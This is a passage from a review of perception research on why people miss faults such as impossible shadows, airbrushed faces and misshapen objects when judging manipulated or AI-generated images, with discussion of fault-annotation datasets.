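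When a shadow was inconsistent, participants who took longer or felt more confident were no more likely to be right. Each extra degree between the wrong shadow and the right one raised the odds of a correct answer by about 3%. Frequent video-game players had about twice the odds of answering correctly compared with other participants, but this result was exploratory and came from only eight altered scenes.

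### Placing shadows and checking reflections

In three further experiments, participants positioned the shadow themselves instead of judging one the researchers had placed. In Experiment 2a, they could turn it all the way round the base of the lamppost, and they put it within 10° of the correct position only 51% of the time. In Experiment 2b, they could also change its size, and they came that close 46% of the time.

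Those rotated shadows sometimes had the wrong shape for their position, which participants could have used as a clue. For Experiment 3, the researchers therefore rendered a separate shadow for each position of the light, so every shadow was possible under some sun. The 114 participants scrolled through eleven versions of each scene and picked the correct one 25% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They picked the correct version or one next to it 55% of the time, compared with at most 27% for guessing. People evidently have a rough idea of where a shadow should fall and accept a wide range of positions around it.

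The last three experiments used the reflection of a street sign in the front of a shiny building. The researchers again showed participants which sign to judge. In Experiment 4, they took the incorrect reflections from a version of the scene in which the sign stood 7 metres further forward or back. The 79 participants did no better than chance, with a d′ of −0.01, and rejected 58% of the correct reflections.

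For Experiment 5, the researchers increased the shift to 10 metres and changed the viewpoint to make the geometry easier to use. The 97 participants now gave the right answer 73% of the time, with a d′ of 0.91. Experiment 6 kept the new viewpoint but returned the shift to 7 metres, and accuracy among 120 participants fell to 62%, with a d′ of 0.46. The larger shift and the new viewpoint both seem to have helped. When the researchers analysed all three experiments together, they found that people caught more of the errors when the angle between the wrong reflection and the right one was larger. They found no sign that people were using the geometric test.

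Nightingale and colleagues suggest that the visual system uses shadows and reflections to make sense of a scene and then discards the details, so people get little practice in judging them. They cite a change-detection experiment in which viewers were slower to notice changes to shadows than to objects, even when the new shadow changed the meaning of the scene. In an earlier experiment with simple shapes, people identified nearly all the scenes in which shadows ran in opposite directions, but were close to chance when the discrepancy was subtle.

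The researchers did not track participants' eyes. The red ellipse makes it almost certain that people looked at the lamppost, but some may have overlooked the other shadows, and a shadow can be judged inconsistent only by comparing it with something else. Part of the failure could therefore come from not looking in the right places. Lack of time is unlikely to explain this, since the average time per picture was at least 17 seconds in every experiment, enough for about 50 fixations.

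### Doctored photographs

People also miss changes to faces if the altered face still looks normal. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017), in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, showed this with photographs that they had altered in five ways:

- airbrushing a person's face, for example by whitening the teeth or removing wrinkles and sweat
- adding or removing an object, such as a boat on a river
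- distorting the geometry, for example by making the top of a bridge lean
- changing a shadow, or flipping a face so that the light fell on the wrong side of it
- making all four kinds of change in one photograph

In the first experiment, 707 people each saw five altered photographs and five originals, never two versions of the same scene. They correctly identified 60% of the altered photographs and 72% of the originals. In the second experiment, with new photographs and 659 people, the figures were 65% and 58%. These participants also had to click on the altered region, even if they believed the photograph was genuine. They chose a correct region 56% of the time, compared with the 17 to 23% expected from guessing.

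They seldom both recognised an airbrushed photograph as altered and located the change, although it was in a face, where people tend to look. More often they did only one. Unlike an artifact, airbrushing does not have to leave anything that looks wrong. People see faces without wrinkles every day, especially in advertisements, so a reviewer who misses the airbrushing has not necessarily missed a visible fault.

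Participants found an added or removed object more often than an airbrushed face, a distorted building or a wrong shadow. The researchers had expected physically impossible changes to be the easiest to detect. This was true in the first experiment but not in the second, where the amount of change in the pixels predicted detection better. Across the 30 altered photographs, the correlation between the amount of change and the detection rate was 0.80. In the first experiment it was 0.34 and not statistically significant, perhaps because image compression had added noise to the measurements. Participants never saw the originals, so they could not have compared the pixels. Larger changes probably led to a bigger mismatch with what they expected.

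In 18% of cases in the second experiment, people correctly called a photograph altered but clicked on the wrong region. Some may have sensed a problem they couldn't locate, like the viewers who noticed that a portrait had changed without knowing how. Many were probably guessing, since participants also called 42% of the originals altered.

### Narrow and wide norms

People learn from experience how much the things in a category normally vary, and something looks wrong when it falls outside that range. The range is narrow for upright faces, which all have the same parts in almost the same arrangement, and people spend their lives telling them apart by small differences. But a lamppost's shadow may be long or short and point in almost any direction, depending on the time of day.

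Diel and Lewis (2022), in *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions*, tested how experience affects people's reactions to distorted faces. They recruited 33 participants each from Britain and Germany and used photographs of ten celebrities, five known mainly in each country, so that each face was familiar to one group and new to the other. They moved the eyes further apart and the mouth further down in four steps. Participants rated how eerie, creepy, strange and repulsive each version looked, and the researchers averaged these ratings to measure uncanniness, the uneasy feeling that something almost human can produce.

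The more distorted a face was, the more uncanny people rated it. Their ratings rose more steeply for upright faces than for inverted ones, and more steeply for familiar faces than for new ones. An upright familiar face seemed less uncanny than an upright new one when neither was distorted, but more uncanny at the strongest distortion. Knowing a particular face apparently gives people a narrower norm for it than they have for faces in general.

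A person could notice a distortion without being disturbed by it, so the participants also judged whether two versions of a face were identical. They were better at telling clearly different versions apart when the faces were upright. Familiarity also helped in the overall analysis, but for upright faces the difference between familiar and new ones was not significant at any single level of distortion. In a second experiment with 42 people, Diel and Lewis found that distortion increased uncanniness more in realistic faces than in stylised ones. Viewers may therefore be stricter about a generated photograph than about a generated cartoon.

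These results could still reflect a mechanism that evolved specifically for faces, for instance to avoid sick people. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* (Diel and Lewis, 2022) therefore repeated the test with greebles, invented objects with a body and several attached parts. Twenty-one students spent about an hour a day for five days learning to recognise 30 greebles by name, while 24 others had no training. Both groups then rated normal greebles and distorted ones with three parts moved.

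Untrained students found the distorted greebles, which had a misplaced part, about as uncanny as the normal ones (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations). After five days of training, the difference was 1.2 standard deviations. An inborn template for human faces cannot explain this effect of training. But greebles look a little like animals, so the experiment doesn't rule out a mechanism for living things. It also tested only one kind of distortion, and students who had learned the greebles' names better did not find the distorted ones more uncanny.

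Norms of different widths can also explain the lighting results. Few people know what shadow a knotted ring should cast, so a wrong one doesn't bother them. A reflection should have nearly the same colour as the object, and participants in Fukiage's study noticed small differences. Background content can therefore have narrow norms, and airbrushing shows that a face can change a good deal and still fall within its norm.

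Nobody has measured the width of people's norms for faces and shadows on a common scale. The lamppost experiments come closest for shadows, where people placed about half of them more than 10° from the correct position. Having to compare a shadow with something elsewhere in the picture surely makes errors harder to spot, but it can't be the whole explanation. Viewers also have to compare a reflection with its object to see that the colour is wrong, and they do this easily.

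### Faults that more looking does not reveal

Getting reviewers to look at a fault in the background does not ensure that they recognize it. In the lamppost experiment, people had an instruction, a red circle and an extra minute to help them, and they still missed more than half of the impossible shadows. Some of the misses may have been decision errors, and some people may not have checked the other shadows. But the low d′ suggests that most of those who missed the error had little sense that anything was wrong. More looking alone will not prevent these recognition errors.

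The evidence on viewing time is less direct, because participants chose how long to look. People who find a picture difficult tend to take longer, which could hide a benefit of extra time. In the experiments with doctored photographs, quick answers were more likely to be correct than slow ones. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to short or long viewing times.

Faults in objects may also be easier to recognise than faults in shadows. A viewer can spot a slack string or a strap that merges into a jacket without working out where the sun is. People who know the object well should still be more likely to recognise the fault, as with the strings of the generated racket. In the greeble paper, Diel and Lewis suggest that the effect of familiarity could extend to written text. If so, a reviewer may spot a malformed letter on a shop sign in English but miss one in a script they can't read.

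## Fifty thousand people judging AI-generated photographs

Kamali and colleagues asked people to tell AI-generated images, including the one of the tennis player, from real photographs. Unlike the researchers who doctored photographs, they set the viewing time at random. They also compared the faults in the images with those people mentioned. These faults were the generators' own mistakes, not planted ones, so they are closer to what a reviewer has to find than a missing bench or a swapped shadow.

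### The website and its images

The researchers ran the test on a public website from February to August 2024, and 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers about 1,083 images. Most of the findings come from the main phase, in which 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers about 149 real photographs and 450 generated images of similar scenes. The generated images came from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. All three are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

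To get the 450 images, the researchers generated more than 3,000 and kept ones that didn't look fake at first glance. For some, they also used software that finds hands and faces and redraws them. In a second phase, they reused the prompts behind 39 of the chosen images and generated at least 11 new images from each, without filtering the results. The hand-picked images looked more real to people than 84% of the new ones. The main set is therefore harder to identify as fake than a generator's ordinary output, and it probably contains fewer deformed hands.

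Visitors saw one image at a time, decided whether it was real or AI-generated, and then learned the answer. If they thought it was AI-generated, they could write down why. From the sixth image on, the website randomly gave them 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or as long as they liked.

On average, people judged generated images correctly 76% of the time and real photographs 74% of the time. These averages leave out 72 images that people got right more than 90% of the time. Before that exclusion, accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. Of the 15,205 visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got at least nine of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. Visitors called 63% of images fake at first, but this bias shrank after a few images.

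### Five types of fault

The researchers sorted the faults into five types. Two are the anatomical and functional implausibilities already described, and the other three are:

- Stylistic artifacts, which affect the look of a picture, such as waxy skin, very soft hair or lighting like that of a film still.
- Violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions or a reflection that faces the wrong way.
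- Sociocultural implausibilities, which are scenes that would be very unlikely in real life, such as people in swimwear at a funeral.

These types describe what is wrong with a picture, not where the fault is. Functional faults are often on a person or in someone's hands, like the pattern on the tennis player's shirt and the racket. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), an illustrated guide to the five types, includes a stethoscope with merged earpieces and a pair of buckles that don't match. The researchers suggest that functional faults often lie away from the main subject, but they did not measure this. Comparing anatomical with functional faults is therefore only a rough way of comparing the main subject with peripheral content.

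### Faults in the images and faults in the comments

To find out how common each type of fault was, the researchers examined the 218 generated images that people had identified as generated less than 80% of the time. Four of the researchers independently listed the faults in every image, and colleagues then reviewed the lists.

Visitors had also written 34,675 comments. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, proposed ten themes and sorted the comments into them. The researchers matched the themes to the five types of fault. The last column below is the share of comments divided by the share of images.

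| Type of fault | Annotated images that contain it | Comments that mention it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | 51.4% | 61% | 1.19 |
| Functional | 58.7% | 21% | 0.36 |
| Stylistic | 39.0% | 30% | 0.77 |
| Physics | 9.2% | 15% | 1.63 |
| Sociocultural | 5.5% | 4% | 0.73 |

Functional faults were the most common type in the images but only the third most common in the comments. Relative to how often each type occurred, people mentioned anatomical faults 3.3 times as often as functional ones. This is consistent with people checking bodies and overlooking objects, but the figures for faults and comments come from different sets of images and are not strictly comparable.

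The 218 images are ones that people often got wrong. An image with an obvious extra finger would probably have scored above 80% and dropped out. This happened to a picture of three students with badly drawn fingers, which scored 84%. Such images could still attract comments, so the selection probably lowers the anatomical figure in the first column and raises it in the second. This could happen because people notice bodies more, but it still means the ratios exaggerate the difference by an unknown amount.

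The comments were also optional, and people may have noticed more than they wrote. Someone who saw both an extra finger and a slack string might mention only the finger, because "fingers" is quick to type and convincing on its own. Some comments must have been about real photographs that people mistook for fakes.

GPT-3.5's sorting adds another uncertainty. One of its themes combined deformed bodies with irregular objects, so a comment about either could have counted towards both types. The percentages in the comments column add up to 131%, so many comments were counted more than once. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) asked people to click on the suspicious spot, so there is no need to guess which part of the picture a comment refers to.

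However, the imbalance in the comments does not depend on GPT-3.5. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, showed 32 US government analysts 97 images, nearly all from the same pool. A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the comments the analysts wrote before training. It classified 58.4% as mentioning anatomical faults and 29.6% as mentioning functional faults, a ratio of about two to one, compared with nearly three to one among the website's visitors. Professional experience evidently did not remove the tendency to write about bodies.

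### Physics faults break the pattern

Violations of physics have the highest ratio in the table, though people would rarely mention them if they simply noticed bodies and neglected everything else. The result is even more surprising because most people in the lamppost experiments missed an impossible shadow even when they knew which one to check.

This may be partly because GPT-3.5 counted any remark about light. One visitor wrote that a picture must be either AI or staged like a film set "because of the lighting", and another complained about smooth skin and a shallow depth of field. GPT-3.5 classified both comments as lighting inconsistencies, although neither describes anything physically impossible.

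The researchers who listed the faults may also have missed some. They found violations of physics in only 20 of the 218 images, and they presumably have the same difficulty with shadows as everyone else. If they missed as many as they found, the true share would be about 18% and the ratio would fall from 1.63 to about 0.8. They probably missed fewer faults of the other types, since a careful person can count fingers or follow a strap.

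Before training, 20% of the analysts' comments mentioned physics. Afterwards only 7% did, although the training covered shadows, reflections and perspective. The analysts may have been using "lighting" to describe a general feeling that something was off, and stopped once they had better words for it, but nobody tested this explanation.

### One second or as long as you like

With one second to look, enough for about three fixations, people correctly identified 72% of both generated and real images. With five seconds, they correctly identified 77% of both. Accuracy on real photographs then levelled off, while accuracy on generated images rose to 80% with ten seconds and 82% with twenty. The website assigned the viewing times at random, so the extra time must have caused the improvement.

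The effect was very large for some images. Only 27% of people recognised one image as generated after one second, compared with 70% after twenty. After one second, 43% of the generated images fooled most people. That figure fell to 17% at twenty seconds and stayed there with no time limit.

Images with functional faults benefited most from the extra time. The researchers write of an "18% improvement" from one second to unlimited time for these images, and 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic faults. It isn't clear whether they mean percentage points or relative gains, and the difference matters:

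| Type of fault | 1 second | 5 seconds | No limit, if the gains are relative | No limit, if they are percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 65% | 73% |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 65% | 70% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The relative reading is more likely. The researchers write "percentage points" elsewhere when they mean them, and the average accuracy for each type across all viewing times was 64 to 65%, which is hard to reconcile with the last column. On the relative reading, accuracy rose by about 10 points for functional faults and by 6 or 7 for the other two types. People did worst on functional faults after a quick glance, but did nearly as well on them as on the other types when they could take their time.

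This fits the idea that people look at the person first and the objects later. But functional faults could also take longer to recognise after a viewer has looked at them. A viewer might see the racket within a second and need several more to work out that the strings are slack. The experiment did not use an eye tracker, so it cannot separate these explanations, but both imply that a reviewer who spends a second or two on each picture will miss more of these faults.

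### Similar averages and difficult portraits

Two other results fit less well with the idea that people catch faults in bodies and miss the rest. First, average accuracy hardly differed between the types, at 64.1% for images with functional faults, 65% for anatomical faults and 64.9% for stylistic ones. If people were much worse at spotting functional faults, the difference would probably be more than a point.

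However, the way the researchers grouped the images makes a large difference unlikely. They counted an image under every type of fault it contained, and the average image contained 1.6 types. Functional faults appeared in 128 images and anatomical ones in 112, so at least 22 of the 218 images must have both. Leaving out every image above 80% also brings the averages closer together. And people can be right about an image without noticing the fault the researchers listed.

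Accuracy also varied more among images with functional faults than among those with anatomical faults. People were close to guessing, with an accuracy between 40% and 60%, on about a third of the images with functional faults (42 of 128) and about a fifth of those with anatomical faults (24 of 112). Since the averages are almost equal, the remaining images with functional faults must have been slightly easier than the remaining ones with anatomical faults. Functional faults seem to range from obvious to nearly invisible, depending on the object and how well people know it.

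Portraits are the more serious difficulty. They consist mostly of a face, which is where people look most, yet they were the hardest generated images to identify:

| Type of scene | Generated images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Looking closely at a face helps only if something is wrong with it. A portrait usually has a simple pose and a blurred background, so the generator has fewer chances to make a mistake. The 2024 guide compares a portrait with no obvious faults to a full-body image with errors in the hands and around the collar. In another pair, the researchers had a generator draw the blurred background of an image in detail, and the ceiling tiles came out irregular. People also retouch real portraits so often that smooth skin is weak evidence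 that a portrait is AI-generated. The result therefore mainly reflects the number of visible faults in a picture, and it doesn't show that people are bad at finding faults in faces.

Even so, viewers may look at a face without knowing what to look for. Before their training, the analysts were right about 69.3% of portraits. The training improved their accuracy on portraits by an estimated 40 percentage points, while the changes for the other three types of scene were not statistically significant. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues think the analysts had relied on hands and body proportions, which close-ups mostly leave out, until the training taught them to notice waxy skin and unnaturally sharp detail. If so, their earlier misses on portraits were largely recognition errors. The estimate is probably too high, since it comes from a small number of answers, but its confidence interval of 27.5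 to 52 points is well above zero.

### Newer generators

All of these images came from generators available in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates progress between 2022 and late 2025 with four pictures of a laboratory presentation, made from the same prompt and each more realistic than the last. *MagicMirror* (2025), a benchmark of visible faults, also finds that newer generators do better, with some exceptions. Faults in bodies have probably become rarer too, but neither source counts them from year to year.

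AI-generated images still contain faults such as wrong numbers of fingers and merged body parts. For *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched about 13,000 images, mainly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, for ones with a single clear fault, and kept 356. These figures can't be used to calculate a fault rate, because the researchers kept only simple scenes in which they could isolate the fault and describe it unambiguously.

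Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested how people judge images that contain no bodies, using the kind of photographs submitted in insurance claims and consumer disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and had six generators recreate each one, without picking out the best results. Each of 136 volunteers judged ten real and ten generated pictures.

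The volunteers were right 64.8% of the time, not counting the 5.4% of answers in which they were unsure. Their success depended heavily on the generator. They recognised 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They could still tell the Gemini pictures from real photographs very slightly (a d′ of about 0.3), since they called only 35.8% of the real photographs generated. Tan and colleagues describe the Flux and Gemini results as indistinguishable from chance because a coin would get 50%, but volunteers who couldn't tell the difference would have flagged only about 36% of the Gemini pictures.

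The test probably made small faults harder to find than they would be for a professional reviewer, because the pictures were at most 450 pixels high and the volunteers could not zoom in. The slowest answers were less accurate than the fastest (60.6% against 72%). As with the doctored photographs, this doesn't mean that extra time is useless, because the volunteers chose how long to take.

People did much better on portraits generated in 2025. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,667 adults judged real portraits and versions of them that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that these adults were right 85% of the time. Accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their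 sixties. The volunteers on the 2024 website had identified only 72.7% of generated portraits, but the researchers running that site had deliberately chosen convincing ones. Kim and colleagues also suggest that people may be learning what AI images look like.

The two experiments used different generators, so their results can't establish that people still catch faults in faces but have lost the ability to catch them in objects. In the experiment with objects, the detection rate varied by 44.5 points across generators but by only about 16 points across kinds of object. The generators alone could easily account for a difference of 20 points between faces and objects. A fair test would show the same people faces and objects made by the same generators.

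### Suspicion of real photographs

When generated images contain fewer visible faults, people who look hard for faults may start to find them in real photographs. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, volunteers were more suspicious of receipts than of pictures of damaged electronics, but slightly worse at telling real ones from generated ones (d′ of about 0.5 against 0.7). They missed fewer of the generated receipts (29.1% against 43.1% for electronics) but rejected more of the real ones (51.3% against 31.2%). They often objected to creases, warped paper and uneven alignment, which are normal on a printed receipt.

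Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, found a similar bias on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss whether an image or video is real. For 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer, the forum's collective verdict was right 72.3% of the time. Users wrongly judged 55 real posts to be AI and missed 24 generated ones. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the odds that they would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month. Users may have become more suspicious, but the posts may also have changed.

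The forum's users wrote about bodies much less often than the website's visitors had. Of the comments that called a post AI, 15.9% mentioned anatomy and 18.8% mentioned the scene or background. These figures show that people often discuss the background when they have plenty of time and can read what others have noticed. They don't show that people's habits changed after 2024, because many posts were videos or had nobody in them. The language models that sorted the comments also tended to file badly drawn fingers under general visual artifacts, a category that covered 22.4% of these comments.

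The table below compares the accuracy figures from these experiments. Each d′ follows from the two percentages beside it.

| Material | Generated items recognised | Real items accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of people, 2024 generators | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Face portraits, July 2025 | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |
| Objects, all six generators | 65% | 64% | 0.8 |
| Objects, Gemini-3-Pro-Image only | 49% | 64% | 0.3 |
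| Reddit posts, collective verdict | 80% | 67% | 1.3 |

All these people knew that some of the pictures were generated, and most only had to judge which ones. A reviewer who also has to consider whether a picture is attractive and matches the request would probably notice fewer faults.

Training can change which faults people mention without clearly helping them catch more generated images. The analysts had a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated and 7 real images. Afterwards, the share of their comments that mentioned anatomical faults fell from 58.4% to 43.5%, while the share that mentioned functional faults, such as a floating chair seat, rose from 29.6% to 39.1%. These shifts are uncertain because only 11 analysts commented both before and after the lesson. Accuracy on generated images rose by an estimated 4 points, which could easily be chance with so few participants. The benefit was clearer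 for real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14 points. The lesson had included real pictures with compression marks and poor focus, so the analysts may have learned that an odd detail is not always a sign of AI.

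## Where people mark and look for faults in AI images and video

Commenters on Kamali's website said what they thought was wrong with an image, but often not where. Clicks show the location more precisely. For *AI-Generated Images*, Silvia Poletti and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology showed 100 people pictures from a set of 52. They asked participants to click on one or two points that looked AI-generated and to explain each choice in writing. Participants could mark anything that seemed artificial, including odd textures and things that didn't belong in the scene.

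All 52 pictures were in fact AI-generated. They came from DALL-E 2, SDXL 1.0, Midjourney 5 and 6, and Flux.1, models released between 2022 and 2024.

### Two clicks per picture

People selected a human subject 69.7% of the time, and faces and hands accounted for 62.3% of the selected items. The two percentages have different denominators. The first seems to be a share of responses to pictures with a person in them. A response usually consisted of two clicks, and it counted as selecting the person if either click landed on them. Someone who clicked on a hand and then a wall had selected both the person and the background. If everybody clicked twice, between 35% and 70% of clicks could have landed on people.

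Poletti and colleagues don't say whether the second percentage is a share of all the items selected in these pictures or only of those on people. If it covers only those on people, more than a third of them were something other than a face or a hand. Either way, faces and hands made up a larger share of the selections than their size would predict, since heads and hands covered only a quarter of a person's area in Broda and de Haas's photographs.

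People clicked on the background less often when the picture contained a person or the background was blurred. Some of this is unavoidable, because a person covers part of the background, a blurred background has fewer visible faults, and a viewer who clicks on the person has at most one click left for everything else. When the person was alone or famous, more of the clicks went to the face. Viewers know how a famous face should look, and Diel and Lewis found that people react more strongly to distortions in faces they know.

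Poletti and colleagues did not map the faults in the pictures, so the clicks cannot show what people missed. If 70% of the clicks on a picture land on the person, for example, that could be because 70% of the visible faults are there or because people neglected the rest of the picture. People could also click only twice, so someone who noticed an extra finger, a misshapen ear and slack racket strings had to leave one out, and the clicks mainly show which faults people put first. The survey also asked people who saw nothing wrong to click, and they may well have chosen the face.

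The researchers compared the clicks with the parts of each picture that influenced four AI detectors. The two matched best in pictures without people, which fits the idea that a person in a picture draws viewers' attention away from other evidence. But a detector can rely on textures that no viewer would notice. Some of the 16 methods for highlighting a detector's evidence also picked out quite different areas of the same picture, so the highlighted areas cannot replace a list of visible faults.

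### Marks on real photographs

Moeßner and Adel (2024), in *Human vs. AI*, also asked people to mark what made a picture look generated, but they mixed in real photographs. Each of 200 participants judged 20 real and 40 generated pictures and, if a particular area had influenced the decision, marked it on a grid of nine squares. Participants marked an area for 54% of the generated pictures and for 63% of the real photographs they mistook for generated ones. People can evidently point to a specific spot in a picture with nothing wrong with it, so some of the clicks in Poletti's survey probably missed the faults too.

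The marks tended to fall on clearly separated objects rather than on background structures, although Moeßner and Adel judged this by eye from the heat maps rather than by counting. Their prompts often named an everyday thing, such as a sandwich, so many of the pictures did not have a person as the main subject. Perhaps people check the main subject of a picture, whatever it is, and it is most often a person.

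### What annotators can label

Developers also pay annotators to mark faults in large sets of generated images, and they use the labels to train software that finds faults automatically. Such software can compare generators, filter training images or serve as a reward model. Annotators can record only the faults that the list of labels allows, so the choice of labels may itself skew the results toward faults in bodies.

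For *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Wang, Zhang and Zhang built the Human Artifact Dataset from 37,554 generated pictures. Annotators drew boxes around badly drawn faces, torsos, arms, hands, legs and feet, and around people with one of these parts missing or one too many. The dataset has no labels for faults in objects, lettering or shadows. An annotator who noticed the tennis player's slack racket strings could not have recorded them, and the picture would have counted as free of faults. Wang and colleagues left out such faults deliberately because they were studying bodies, but the omission becomes a problem if developers treat the unmarked pictures as generally sound.

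In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tested fault-finding software on this dataset and four others, some of which covered more than bodies. To make the datasets comparable, they ignored every label that did not concern a person, so a picture with garbled lettering but a well-drawn person counted as having no faults. Their software also zooms in to check for faults, but only on people, faces and hands.

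The table shows the two most common body labels in each dataset. An image can have several labels.

| Dataset | Faults on the original list | Most common body labels |
|---|---|---|
| AbHuman | Seven body parts, plus a "not human" label | Hands 63.0%, feet 8.0% |
| Human Artifact Dataset | Badly drawn, missing or extra body parts | Hands (severe) 60.0%, arms (severe) 14.8% |
| SynArtifact | Thirteen kinds, including lettering, texture and lighting | Hands 38.6%, faces 29.5% |
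| *MagicMirror* | People, animals, objects and how they fit together | Hands 31.8%, several body faults at once 27.1% |
| AIGC-HA | Missing or extra body parts, including ears and eyes | Missing hands 23.7%, missing ears 21.1% |

Hands come first in all five datasets. The rest of the ranking depends partly on which labels annotators could use. Missing ears come second in AIGC-HA, which has a label for them. AbHuman and *MagicMirror* have no such label, so their annotators could record a missing ear only as a fault of the head or face. Those make up 7.7% of faults in AbHuman and 5.9% in *MagicMirror*. The images also differ, since those in AIGC-HA come from a video generator.

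A longer list of labels does not remove the imbalance. *MagicMirror*, with 343,269 pictures, has labels for objects, shadows and background details, but it divides faults in people into seven subtypes and gives misshapen objects of every kind, from furniture to rackets, a single label. Under its instructions, annotators generally recorded only the two most obvious faults in a picture and ignored mistakes in lettering. They also did not count a fault if they could not identify it within three seconds, for instance because it was small or in a blurred background.

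By this standard, 61.5% of the faulty pictures had a fault in a person's anatomy and 21.9% had a misshapen object. Only 0.15% had a fault in light or shadow, and 0.11% had an abnormal background detail. When Kamali and colleagues listed faults without a time limit, they found functional faults more often than anatomical ones, and violations of physics in 9.2% of the images.

The comparison is loose, because Kamali and colleagues chose convincing images. They would also class a strap that merges into a jacket as a functional fault, whereas *MagicMirror* has a separate label for elements that overlap wrongly, and 27% of its faulty pictures have that label. The difference for shadows is harder to dismiss. People in the lamppost experiment missed more than half of the wrong shadows with no time limit, so they would notice very few under a three-second rule.

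Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, gave annotators more freedom and much more time. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, has about 18,000 pictures, mostly from versions of Stable Diffusion, and three people annotated each one. The list of faults to mark covered distorted bodies, distorted objects, nonsensical lettering, unrealistic content, blur and anything else that looked wrong. Each person spent about 200 seconds on each picture, or about 3,000 hours in total, including time spent scoring the picture and comparing it with the prompt. The annotators still marked faces and hands more than necessary, and the researchers gave them frequent feedback to make them less fussy about both.

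Liang and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arose because the pictures had more faults in faces and hands, and because people may naturally pay more attention to them. They did not measure how much each reason contributed. They also found an excess of marks on faces and hands, but these were false alarms and do not show that annotators overlooked faults in objects. A body-centred list cannot be the only cause of the imbalance, since it appeared even when annotators could mark anything.

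The researchers then averaged the three annotators' marks. If all three marked a distorted hand and only one marked a distorted chair, the chair would get a third of the hand's weight in the training data, even if both faults were equally bad.

### Overlooked arms and disputed hands

When Wang and colleagues tested the software they had trained on their dataset, they examined cases in which it confidently marked a fault that the annotators had not. Two of these were a distorted face and a figure with extra arms, which the researchers think the annotators overlooked because they were in a less prominent part of the picture. The annotators were looking only for faults in bodies and still missed a face in the background, so the peripheral content that reviewers miss can include people.

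In two other pictures, the software marked an extra hand that might have belonged to somebody else in the scene. An annotator may have noticed such a hand and accepted it as another person's, which would be a decision error if it wasn't. These are only four examples, and Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many faults their annotators missed. Their software was trained only on bodies, so it could not have revealed an overlooked fault in a racket string.

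Burgess and colleagues measured how far people disagree about hands. They had ten people judge whether each of 600 pictures, taken from three of the datasets, contained a badly drawn hand. The majority flagged only 62% of the pictures in which the original annotators had labelled a faulty hand. Of the pictures the majority flagged, 19% had no such label. Agreement between pairs of participants, measured by kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

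These participants knew which part of the body to check, so most of their misses were probably not search errors. The pictures that split the group five to five often had small, blurred or partly hidden hands, and some were in an artistic style that might allow a roughly drawn hand. The original labels also came from people, so the 38% that the majority did not flag may include normal hands that the first annotators wrongly marked as faulty, as happened in RichHF-18K.

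### How many faults were in faces and hands

People may click on faces and hands because generators made most of their mistakes there. The labels support this explanation well for hands, but for faces they support it only in the oldest generator. The table shows the badly drawn body parts that annotators marked in Wang and colleagues' test pictures, excluding missing and extra parts.

| Generator | Badly drawn parts | Hands | Faces |
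|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 583 | 39% | 25% |
| SDXL | 5,591 | 62% | 4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 653 | 86% | 1% |
| Midjourney | 676 | 87% | 0.6% |

If annotators looked at faces first, they would have found more of the faults there, which would raise the figures in the last column, so the true share is probably no higher. *MagicMirror* reports similar figures, with a facial fault in 5% of its faulty images and a hand fault in 32%. Another 25% are labelled as having several body faults at once, which may include some facial faults.

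In Poletti's survey, then, clicks on faces in the DALL-E 2 pictures may have followed real faults, while those in the Midjourney pictures would be more likely to reflect where people look. Separate figures for each generator would be a simple test, because people who follow the faults should click on faces much less often in the Midjourney pictures. The test would be imperfect, since participants could also click on a face whose skin looked too smooth, which annotators may not count as a fault. The *MagicMirror* annotators, for example, were told to ignore a general AI-generated look.

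The labels are much weaker evidence about whether people neglect objects. Every count comes from human annotators, who may have the same habits as the people in the survey, and some lists leave out objects. The count would be fairer if annotators inspected each picture one small tile at a time, so that they checked a racket as closely as a face.

Real faults in hands are also becoming less common. Annotators for *MagicMirror* found a fault of some kind in 60% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 but only 37% of those from FLUX.1-dev, which also drew hands correctly noticeably more often. A reviewer who learned to check hands first will find fewer faults there as generators improve.

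### Where people look in generated video

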